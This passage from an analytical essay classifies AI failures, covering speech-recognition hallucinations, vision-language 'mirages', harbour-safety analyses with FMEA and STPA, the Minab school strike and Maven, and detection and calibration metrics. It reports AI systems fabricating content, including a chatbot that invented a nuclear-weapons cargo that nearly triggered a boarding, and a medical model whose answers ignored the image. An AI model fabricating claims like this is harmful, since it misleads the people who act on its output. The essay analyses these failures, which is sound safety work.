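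Silence seems to provoke inventions. They appeared in 1.7 per cent of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the control group. On average, 41 per cent of the audio from people with aphasia contained no voice, against 15 per cent for the control group. Later tests on audio without speech produced far higher rates. Zolkepli found that one version, Whisper large-v3, wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room tone and 97 per cent of 600 clips of music. According to *AURA* (2026), the same version got 1.9 per cent of words wrong on clearly read speech but wrote text for 89 per cent of clips of city sounds. A low word error rate on speech therefore did not show how the system would handle audio without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that testers need another measure for such audio because the correct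 transcript is empty, so any text is an invention. With an empty transcript, $N$ in the formula would be zero.

Even in speech recognition, word error rates and hallucination rates can vary separately. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the errors of 20 speech recognition models into hallucinations and others. Whisper large-v3 had nearly the same word error rate on medical conversations (19.2 per cent) as on US Supreme Court hearings (18.8 per cent), but 4.5 per cent of its medical transcripts contained hallucinations, compared with 15.4 per cent of its court transcripts. The figure for simulated air traffic control speech was 17.6 per cent. These results favour measuring the two rates separately. But both rates also tended to rise as the recordings became less like a standard set of read speech, as would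 be expected if hallucinations and other errors were of one kind.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the problem was specific to OpenAI. They ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies and found no comparable inventions. This comparison favoured the rivals, because the segments had been chosen for Whisper's failures on them. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech recognisers, all built on newer models, produced text for 25 to 36 per cent of recordings that contained only noise. OpenAI improved its service, and when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, 12 still produced inventions.

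Training Whisper to invent less can make it miss more real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version whose developers had trained it partly on audio without speech. It wrote words on only 7 of the 42 clips of room tone, but recovered just 41.1 per cent of short spoken phrases, against 69.8 per cent for Whisper large-v3. The harbour would face a similar trade-off if it raised its threshold, with fewer false alarms but more misses. Zolkepli then improved on both of the Malay version's results by training Whisper on audio without speech and on recordings of the phrases it tended to invent, such as "thank you for watching". His best version wrote words on 1 of the 42 clips and recovered 82.7 per cent of spoken phrases. He wrote both the training method and the test, so an independent check would be useful.

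Zolkepli blames the decoder, which writes fluent text even when the audio contains little information. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder's internal values differ depending on whether Whisper will invent text. By adjusting those values, they cut large-v3's hallucination rate on audio without speech from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent. The system may therefore contain a warning sign that the user can't see.

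### Vision-language models that describe absent objects and images

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, raise the same problem for cameras. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a common division of their errors into perceptual hallucinations, which are claims about things that are not in the image, and semantic hallucinations, which are wrong claims about things that are. If such a model described the harbour's tanker as "a cargo ship", researchers could call that a semantic hallucination, although the same mistake by a recogniser would just be a wrong label. "Hallucination" therefore already covers misreading in this field, as it does in Cummings's wider use.

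Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, reports that leading models wrote detailed descriptions of images they had not been given, including signs of disease in medical scans. They also scored highly on tests of image understanding without the images, because the wording of the questions contained enough clues to the answers. Their scores fell markedly when they were explicitly instructed to guess.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) distinguishes what it calls mirage from hallucination. A model hallucinates when it invents a detail in a valid image, and produces a mirage when it treats a blank or unrelated image as the evidence the question was about. The paper traces mirage to training data that never include a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns how to respond to one. Further training eliminated mirages on blank images, but some remained on real images of the right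 kind from the wrong case, such as another patient's scan. The model also began to refuse some questions about valid images.

A mirage can produce a correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested medical vision-language models by changing the image and checking whether the answer changed. One model had been trained on images with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In 60.9 per cent of the cases where it made a claim about what the image showed, its answer stayed the same whatever the image. Some of those answers will have been right, so an ordinary error rate would count them as successes. This gives some support to Wood and colleagues' remark that many fabrications happen to be true, and the test adds a way to separate answers that depend on the image from those that do not.

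### Dividing by system or by behaviour

These cases count against classifying an error by the type of system that made it. Whisper is a generative model, but most of its mistakes on clear speech are ordinary misrecognitions. Wood and colleagues describe GAMECHANGER, a US defence search tool that uses a language model mainly to find policy documents, and think it avoids many of the problems of language models because it produces little text. Its typical errors would be misses (relevant documents it fails to find) and false alarms (irrelevant documents it returns).

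Knowing the type of system still helps, because it narrows down which errors are possible before anyone has seen one. A harbour authority buying a recogniser with six labels does not need to test it for invented radio calls. If the supplier later replaces the recogniser with a vision-language model that writes descriptions such as "tanker inbound, deck crew visible", the authority does need to test for fabrication, even though the cameras and the job are the same. Wood and colleagues are right that calling both systems "AI" would hide this change, but calling them both "camera systems" would hide it too.

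A division by behaviour works better for errors that have already happened. The tester asks whether the wrong output distorts something in the input. "Take" came from "pick", and the box labelled "pleasure craft" came from the crest of a wave, but nothing in the recording corresponds to the mixing bowl. Testers can partly check this by running the same input twice to see which words change, as Koenecke and colleagues did, or by withholding the input to see whether the system still makes the claim. In the harbour, they could give the language model an empty folder of documents and see whether it still reports a radio call.

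Mishearings and fabrications are sometimes hard to tell apart. Atwany and colleagues give the example of a patient who said "probably i i had asthma", which one system transcribed as "What about Erasmus?" A human reviewer called this a hallucination, although "Erasmus" sounds enough like "asthma" to be a mishearing. Two human reviewers agreed on such judgements about 71 per cent of the time. Some of the 20 models, such as HuBERT, only assign letters to short slices of sound and have no decoder to write fluent text. Yet the language model that sorted the errors found hallucinations in 12 per cent of HuBERT's medical transcripts, compared with 4.5 per cent of Whisper large-v3's. It seems more likely that the language model counted badly garbled words as inventions than that a system without a text generator fabricated text. If so, a comparison of fabrication rates between systems with and without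 a text generator depends partly on how the tester separates garbled words from fabrications.

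## The view that a failure is defined by its effect on the decision

On a third view, engineers should classify a failure by its effect on the decision. Suppose a patient says "asthma" and the transcription software writes "Erasmus". A doctor who relies on the transcript doesn't learn that the patient has asthma and may prescribe a beta blocker, a heart drug that can set off an attack. A safety engineer doesn't need to settle whether the software misheard "asthma" or invented "Erasmus", because the danger to the patient is the same.

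*When AI Gets it Wrong* (Alsayed, 2026) sorts errors in medication advice by their effect on the decision. Missing a harmful interaction between two drugs can lead to a severe reaction, flagging a harmless pair can lead to a needless change of treatment, and a wrong dose can poison the patient or leave the illness untreated. These categories apply equally to a recogniser that scores drug pairs and a language model that writes advice.

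The harbour example supports this view. The duty officer might read "channel clear" when a fishing boat is in the way because the recogniser missed the boat, because the language model left its mark out of the report, or because a camera cable had come loose. Under the other two views, the loose cable would be irrelevant because it is not an AI error. But the tanker comes in whatever the cause, and a radar check before entry would guard against all three. Engineers use the word hazard for a state of the system that can lead to harm if other conditions are bad. Here the hazard is a tanker and a small boat on converging courses with nobody warning either.

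### Faults, errors and failures

Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr set out the standard vocabulary for this in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Their "error" is narrower than the everyday word, because a wrong label on the officer's screen is already a failure of the recogniser. When one component feeds another, its failure becomes a fault for the next:

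$$\text{fault} \xrightarrow{\text{activation}} \text{error} \xrightarrow{\text{propagation}} \text{failure} \xrightarrow{\text{causation}} \text{fault} \rightarrow \cdots$$

For the missed boat, the fault may be a training set with very few images of fog. This fault is dormant on clear days. Fog activates it, and the recogniser computes a score of 0.2 for a patch of sea that contains a boat. That incorrect score is the error. Because the score is below the threshold, the recogniser draws no box, which is its failure. This failure becomes a fault in the language model's input. The resulting report describes the channel as clear, the officer believes it, and the tanker enters.

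The chain that leads to an invented cargo starts with a different fault. Suppose the language model's training favoured complete reports over reports with gaps. A manifest with a blank cargo line activates this fault, the model gives a high probability to the word "explosives", and the report lists explosives on a ship that carries grain. As before, the report then changes the officer's beliefs, which lead to an order.

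An engineer can interrupt either chain at any step. If the recogniser scores the boat at 0.2 in one frame and 0.9 in the next, the error never becomes a dangerous failure. Avizienis and colleagues also separate failures that the system signals from failures that it doesn't. A camera that goes dark and sounds an alarm is less dangerous than one that keeps sending an image of empty water.

### A failure mode and effects analysis of the harbour

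Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a worksheet to examine a system's possible failures before they happen. The US military documented a procedure for it in 1949, and manufacturers still use versions of it. A team lists each failure mode and its effect, then usually scores it from 1 to 10 on severity (how much harm it does), occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (how likely it is to slip past the existing checks). A high detectability score therefore means the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

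Here is a worksheet for the harbour, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect on the decision | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fishing boat gets no mark in fog | The officer lets a tanker in, and it may run the boat down | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| The report lists explosives on a grain ship | The officer closes the channel until a patrol has inspected the ship | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |

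The equal products don't show that the two failures deserve equal attention, because the scores are only ranks. Multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as one and a half times as bad as a severity of 6, but the ranks show only that it is worse. Suppose an occurrence score of 4 stands for one watch in 1,000 and a score of 6 for one watch in 50, and the authority values the harm from a fatal collision at 10 million euros and from a closed channel at 50,000. If the checks catch neither failure, the missed boat costs an average of 10,000 euros per watch and the invented cargo 1,000. The equal detectability scores stand for equal chances of getting past the checks, so the ratio remains ten to one.

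Relabelling the ranks can also change the result. If the team scores a fatal collision 10, the missed boat leads by 240 to 216. If it leaves the collision at 9 and scores a closed channel 7, the invented cargo leads by 252 to 216. Both versions still rate a collision as worse than a closure, so the team's opinion about severity has not changed. The arithmetic is also coarse, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. Partly because of such problems, American and German car industry bodies replaced the product in their joint handbook of 2019 with a table that gives most weight to severity.

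Each row also covers only one failure at a time, which a better formula would not fix. Neither row would describe the accident if, on a foggy night, the report wrongly listed explosives on the grain ship and the officer sent out a patrol boat that hit the fishing boat the recogniser had missed.

### Unsafe actions and triggering conditions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the orders people and machines give. The analyst lists the hazards, draws a diagram of who can order what and what information comes back, and then asks how each order could be unsafe. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas give four answers. A controller can fail to give a needed order, give one that creates a hazard, give it too early, too late or out of sequence, or keep it in force for too short or too long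 a time. The table combines the last two as bad timing:

| Unsafe action | After a missed vessel | After an invented cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The officer does not hold the tanker outside | The report says "grain" for a ship carrying explosives, and the officer does not order an escort |
| Wrongly given | The officer sends a patrol boat across water where the fishing boat is | The report says "explosives" for a grain ship, and the officer closes the channel |
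| Badly timed | The mark appears late, and so does the order to stop | The officer keeps the channel closed for hours after the inspection because the report still lists explosives |

Both failures can lead to all three kinds of unsafe action, so the authority can't predict the harm just from knowing that the language model invented a cargo. It has to know which cargo, and which order depends on it. Testers who count only right and wrong outputs can easily overlook timing. A tanker at 10 knots covers about 300 metres a minute. If the recogniser first marks the boat when it is 600 metres ahead, a tester may record a correct detection, but the officer has two minutes to act and a loaded tanker may need more than a kilometre to stop.

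Analysts using STPA then ask why a competent officer would give such an order. Usually the officer has a false picture of the channel because information was wrong, late or missing. The remedy can be a rule about the order itself, which works even if nobody knows why the recogniser failed to detect the boat. For example, no tanker may enter in fog until radar has confirmed that the channel is empty.

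ISO 21448 (2022), a road-vehicle standard, uses the term "triggering condition" for the specific circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour. The standard covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, because the design was inadequate for the situation or people misused the vehicle in a way its makers could have foreseen. The term is also useful for the harbour examples. The triggering condition for the missed boat is fog combined with a small, low hull. For the invented cargo, it is a blank cargo line, perhaps because nobody specified what the report should say when the manifest gives no cargo.

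Under the standard, developers should find hazardous scenarios they do not yet know about and make the known ones safe enough. As with operating conditions, this is easier for the recogniser, because testers can lower the visibility step by step and watch the misses increase. Testers of the language model can try blank lines, unfamiliar layouts and conflicting entries, but still have little idea which conditions they have left out.

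Under the effect-based view, poor detection in fog matters to the harbour board because it makes "channel clear" more dangerous to rely on, however rarely the language model invents a cargo. The board would have good reason to bar the report from using those words in fog. Removing the language model would not stop the system from missing boats.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The case is the strongest argument for the effect-based view because, as far as anyone has shown, the failure was neither a recogniser's misreading nor a fabrication.

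The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a June Bloomberg article that ran in the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. According to Bloomberg, the New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst recognised a probable school and told one other person.

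Avizienis and colleagues would call the missing link a fault and the outdated entry an error. The error did no visible harm for years, until the school appeared on a target list as a military site. An FMEA of the targeting system would need a row for "record out of date", and an STPA would need to cover how news of a change reaches the person who approves the strike. A test of a recogniser's misses or a language model's fabrications would not cover the outdated record or how news of a change is passed on.

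Almost any disaster can be made to fit such a scheme afterwards, so a fairer test is whether an analyst could have listed this failure beforehand. Bloomberg's June article suggests that an analyst could have. One former senior intelligence official said that in the mid-2010s some targeting data on places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, described the target database as having "long-standing deficiencies". The database dates from the 1980s, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

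AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In March the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), confirmed from two sources that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to the US military. The Post attributed the mistake to a probable intelligence error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. In September Bloomberg published a fuller account, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes.

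Those officials said that staff entered the site under its old classification in Maven, the US platform described earlier, and that the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes. It is not clear why some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven and has an obvious interest in avoiding blame, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since built a function that re-checks the intelligence behind each target, and this has already caught some anomalies.

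The evidence supports some of these claims better than others:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base years before the strike | Commercial satellite images, which show dividing walls by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018 |
| The US military used Maven in the war | Public statements by Pentagon officials |
| The Minab site went through Maven with its old classification, and staff relied on Maven too much | Unnamed officials who described the Pentagon investigation |
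| A vision model misread the site, or a language model invented something about it | No public evidence |
| AI chose the target by itself | No public evidence |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications and proposed courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He was describing the war in general, not the strike on the Minab school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the tools in Maven that run on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system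 made a decision independently.

People may still have misread the site. The Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, after the football pitch appeared, so even the old pictures may have contained signs of a school. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior commander at the site and had recklessly failed to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. An outdated record and a false tip could both have contributed. The Pentagon's report might settle some of this, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

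If the September account is right, the staff who expected a warning took its absence as a sign that the record was sound, much like the officer who sees no box and concludes that there is no boat. Maven may have had no function for checking the age of a record, in which case it did not malfunction. The misplaced trust would still be a concern under ISO 21448, because makers could have foreseen it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to expect such tools to do things that the contracts do not promise.

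Other checks had weakened. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. Central Command carried out the strike, and its team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether a review would have caught the mistake. An engineer filling in an FMEA would still have had to raise the detectability score after the cuts, even if the software had not changed.

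### Severity as a judgement

Critics can object that this view replaces something testers can count with something they have to judge. Anyone can count the boats without boxes, but the 9 for a collision and the 6 for a closed channel are somebody's opinion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) concedes this about its own taxonomy, which covers failures of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks through other software. It rates twelve examples, five as critical and seven as high, and describes the ratings as illustrative assessments by the authors, not validated risk scores.

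Syed and colleagues' table shows why the warning matters. They rate fabricated citations in a medical report as critical, but evidence fabrication was among the errors that reviewers in Farrow and colleagues' study disagreed about most. They also combine four things in each rating: how far the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and how easily someone could notice the failure in time. A reader who disagrees with a rating cannot tell which of the four to dispute. FMEA avoids this problem for detectability by recording it in a separate column.

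A more basic weakness of Alsayed's study is that Alsayed wrote the scenarios and assigned the AI's answers. The resulting counts of three missed dangers, two wrong doses and one false alarm therefore describe the design of the exercise rather than the behaviour of any system, yet Alsayed treats the number of missed dangers as a significant finding. The paper also defines ten scenarios but tabulates only eight.

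Alsayed also ranks missed dangers above false alarms, which seems reasonable for drug interactions but is unsafe as a general rule. The chatbot error about a Chinese ship's cargo, mentioned earlier, was a false alarm. According to a CNN report relayed by Business Today, an analyst at a US special operations headquarters in Hawaii asked the chatbot to assess the ship's manifest, and it invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard briefing without checking it, and commanders approved an interception. A last-minute intervention stopped armed personnel as they were preparing to board. The same failure got a 6 in the harbour worksheet, but here it could have started a fight between two nuclear powers.

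A severity score therefore applies only to a particular use of a model. The harbour cannot copy the navy's score, and it should revise its own if the report starts going to people with different powers. This limits how well a classification by effect transfers between settings, although the decisions it is meant to protect are also specific to their settings.

Judged scores can still be good enough to act on. In the harbour's estimate in euros, the missed boat was ten times as costly as the invented cargo. Two board members who put the cost of a collision at 5 million and 20 million euros would differ by a factor of four but still agree on which failure to fix first. If their estimates ranged from 500,000 to 20 million, the order could change, and they would have to settle the severity before spending money on either component. The occurrence scores can be measured, because the authority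 can count how many boats the recogniser misses in fog and how many cargoes the language model invents.

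## How recognition errors are measured and what poor conditions do to them

To put a rate on the boats the recogniser misses, the authority has to look at images it marked and images it left alone. The simplest unit is the whole image. Either there is a vessel in it or there isn't, and either the recogniser marks one or it doesn't. Here are invented counts for 10,000 images of a quiet stretch of the channel:

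| | Marks a vessel | Marks nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel in the image | 49 hits | 1 miss | 50 |
| No vessel in the image | 199 false alarms | 9,751 correct rejections | 9,950 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of vessels that the recogniser finds, here 49 out of 50, or 98 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of empty images that it marks, here 199 out of 9,950, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of its marks that are right, here 49 out of 248, or just under 20 per cent.

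An officer who reads "98 per cent sensitivity, 2 per cent false alarms" would probably not expect four alarms in five to be false. The cause is rarity. Only 0.5 per cent of the images contain a vessel, and 2 per cent of a great many empty images is more than 98 per cent of a few occupied ones. With $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false alarm rate and $\pi$ for the share of images that contain a vessel,

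$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If the supplier tests the same recogniser on a collection in which half the images contain a vessel, $\pi$ is 0.5 and precision is 98 per cent. The supplier can honestly report that figure, but the harbour will still get 20 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision on the quiet channel without losing any hits, the recogniser could mark only about 5 of the 9,950 empty images as containing a vessel.

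Overall accuracy, the share of all images that the recogniser gets right, is even less useful here. The recogniser in the table scores 98 per cent, but one that never marked anything would score 99.5 per cent.

### Moving the threshold

Each count in the table belongs to one threshold. If the authority raises it, the same recogniser on the same images might give these results (again invented):

| Threshold | Hits out of 50 | False alarms out of 9,950 | Precision |
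|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49 | 199 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 95% |

Testers often plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold to produce the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with a vessel scores higher than a randomly chosen empty one, counting a tie as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The area doesn't depend on how rare vessels are, so it is a fair way to compare two recognisers. But it is a poor guide to what the officer will experience in a night, because all three rows of the table fall in the leftmost 2 per cent of the plot. A curve of precision against recall separates the three rows clearly.

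The authority cannot tell from either curve which row to choose. The middle row gives the officer 179 fewer false alarms but four more missed boats, and whether that is better depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed boat each cause.

### Boxes, overlap and average precision

A recogniser that draws boxes needs a further rule, because a box can be roughly right. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the recogniser's box $A$ shares with the true box $B$, divided by the area that they cover together:

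$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Many tests count a box as a hit if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. If a ship's true box is 40 pixels wide and 10 high, a box of the right size but 3 pixels too far left has an overlap of 370/430, or 0.86, and passes. For a distant fishing boat 8 pixels wide and 4 high, the same 3-pixel shift gives an overlap of 20/44, or 0.45, and the box fails. The tester then records two errors, a missed boat and a false alarm, although the officer would have seen a box almost on top of the boat.

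When a recogniser draws boxes, testers also can't sensibly fill in the table's cell for correct rejections, because an image contains an almost unlimited number of places where the recogniser could have drawn a box and didn't. They instead report false alarms per image or per hour, or precision. In the counts that Tsourveloudis published for aerial images, for example, the best detector had a sensitivity of about 25 per cent and a precision of about 31 per cent.

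Average precision combines the two over all thresholds. The tester sorts the marks by score, works down the list and notes the precision each time a hit raises the recall:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

Suppose there are four vessels, and the recogniser's marks, from highest score to lowest, are hit, hit, false alarm, hit, false alarm. The recogniser never finds the fourth vessel. Precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 3/4, and each hit adds a quarter to the recall, so average precision is $(1 + 1 + 0.75)/4$, or 69 per cent. False alarms scored below the last hit do not affect the result, however many there are.

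The best result that Liezenga and colleagues obtained on military images was an average precision just under 30 per cent. A detector with that score could have found most of the people and vehicles while raising many false alarms, or found few of them with hardly any false alarms, so the score doesn't mean that it missed 70 per cent of them. Some tests also average over stricter overlap thresholds, up to 0.95, which lowers the score further. The measure is good for ranking detectors, but an officer can't use it to work out how many boats a detector will miss.

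### Testing in fog, snow and darkness

The cheapest way to test a recogniser in bad weather is to spoil good images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced a test called ImageNet-C. They took a standard collection of 50,000 photographs and applied 15 kinds of damage, among them blur, camera noise, snow, frost and fog, each at five levels of severity. For each kind $c$ they added up a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

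$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a common network at the time, got 23.9 per cent of the clean images wrong and had a mean corruption error of 76.7 per cent. The second figure means that ResNet-50 made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images, not that it got three-quarters of them wrong. Recent models do much better. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean corruption error well under half of ResNet-50's for a very large vision model.

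Graded damage lets a tester see where performance gives way, but the grades need to correspond to something outside the computer. "Fog, severity 3" is no help to a harbour that measures visibility in metres. The haze model described earlier can supply the link. Meteorologists define visibility $V$, roughly, as the distance over which 5 per cent of the light from a beam gets through, so in even fog the share that arrives from a boat at distance $d$ is

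$$t = 0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

When visibility is 1 kilometre, a boat 500 metres away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast with the water, and a boat 2 kilometres away keeps 0.25 per cent. ImageNet-C lays its fog over the picture as a pattern that ignores distance, so near and far objects fade alike. To test a harbour system on realistic artificial fog, testers would need to know how far away each boat was.

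Besides reducing contrast, real weather makes wet decks reflect lights, covers outlines with snow and leaves drops on the lens. It also makes images harder to label correctly, since the person labelling them can't see through the fog either. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a collection of 4,006 street images taken in fog, snow, rain and at night, pairs each with an image of about the same place in normal conditions, which annotators could consult when labelling. Because boats move, labelling the harbour images would need radar or ships' position broadcasts instead of a clear image from another time.

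Tests with real objects can reveal failures that testers would not have thought to simulate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, drove three cars with automatic emergency braking towards a pedestrian dummy at night. Its 2025 report, *High-visibility clothing makes pedestrians invisible to crash prevention systems*, found that two of the cars hit the dummy in more than four runs out of five, while the third hit it once. Those two cars did even worse when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers, and this effect would not have appeared in tests that only darkened daytime pictures.

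Poor conditions can also make a recogniser look better than it is. If fog lowers all the scores and the threshold stays where it was, the software marks fewer boats and fewer waves. It might find only 10 of 50 boats but raise no false alarms, which gives a precision of 100 per cent. The officer would see few marks on the screen in the worst weather of the year. A sensitivity of 98 per cent on clear days would not by itself limit how many boats the software could miss in fog.

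### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Misses in fog would be less dangerous if the recogniser's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy, because the software could then pass doubtful cases to the officer. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this on damaged images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, generally got worse as the damage increased, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on damaged ones. Of the methods they compared, groups of separately trained models held up best.

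The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

This is the expected calibration error, with $n_b$ predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ in total. Suppose the harbour's recogniser makes 100 marks on a clear day with a score of 0.9, and 90 are right. In fog it makes 100 marks with a score of 0.8, and 50 are right. Its confidence fell by 10 points but its accuracy fell by 40, so the calibration error rose from zero to 30 points. An officer who has learned to trust marks scored above 0.75 would still trust the marks made in fog, half of which are wrong.

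The best-known military example has a much larger gap, and people often retell it wrongly. It comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its news digest of 13 December. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that recognised missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time, while its own estimate was 90 per cent.

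So the 90 per cent was the program's own confidence, and nobody had measured it as a success rate. Khlaaf's version on PBS attributes that confidence to people, saying the Air Force thought the model was 90 per cent accurate. Military Times distinguishes confidence from success rate but says the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", whereas Simpson was describing a test. Weather played no part in his account. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which of them caused the poor performance.

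Defense One did not report the number of images, the threshold or the number of false alarms. "Right 25 per cent of the time" could mean that the program found a quarter of the missiles or that a quarter of the objects it marked were missiles. The 90 per cent is also ambiguous, since it could be an average score or the share of answers that passed some level of confidence. On any of these readings, the program's confidence was badly wrong. Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Cummings told the same outlet that such brittleness arises when too many of the training images come from one viewpoint. Car makers can collect more images, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are hard to get.

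### The figures for Maven

The accuracy figures usually cited for Maven come from a Bloomberg feature of February 2024. As relayed in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. According to the summary, the training data emphasised deserts, and Maven's success rate dropped in other surroundings.

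People who cite Bloomberg's feature often add that the rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. Khlaaf gave the same figure on PBS without mentioning snow, along with an average of 50 per cent. She credited both figures to an investigation two years earlier, which fits the date of Bloomberg's feature, but she didn't explain why her average was 50 per cent rather than 60.

"Identified objects correctly" sounds like sensitivity, but it could also mean the share of boxes with the right label. If the software found 60 of 100 tanks and raised 10 false alarms, its sensitivity would be 60 per cent and its precision 86 per cent. If it raised 600 false alarms, its sensitivity would still be 60 per cent, but its precision would be 9 per cent. The relayed figures omit the number of images, the threshold, the number of false alarms and the date of the test. It is also unclear whether the analysts and the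 software saw the same pictures or had the same time to look at them.

The drop in snow is believable, because recognisers trained on one kind of scene tend to do worse on others. But it is a weaker measurement than the 60 per cent figure, because "snow" might mean falling flakes, white ground or snow-covered tanks, and each needs a different fix.

Other evidence about the programme is more favourable but no more exact. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, American soldiers first struck a target that an AI program had found in the summer of 2020, when a rocket destroyed a decommissioned tank at an Army base in North Carolina. A single hit doesn't establish an accuracy rate. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, described results from a later exercise. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that AI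 had cut some decisions from as much as five hours to one while improving accuracy. These results don't necessarily conflict with the later figures of 60 and 84, because O'Callaghan was talking about people working with the software, while those figures compare the software with people. Neither report gives the accuracy of people and software together, which a commander would want to know.

### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

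The most detailed public record of a recogniser in poor visibility comes from road vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Tesla added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

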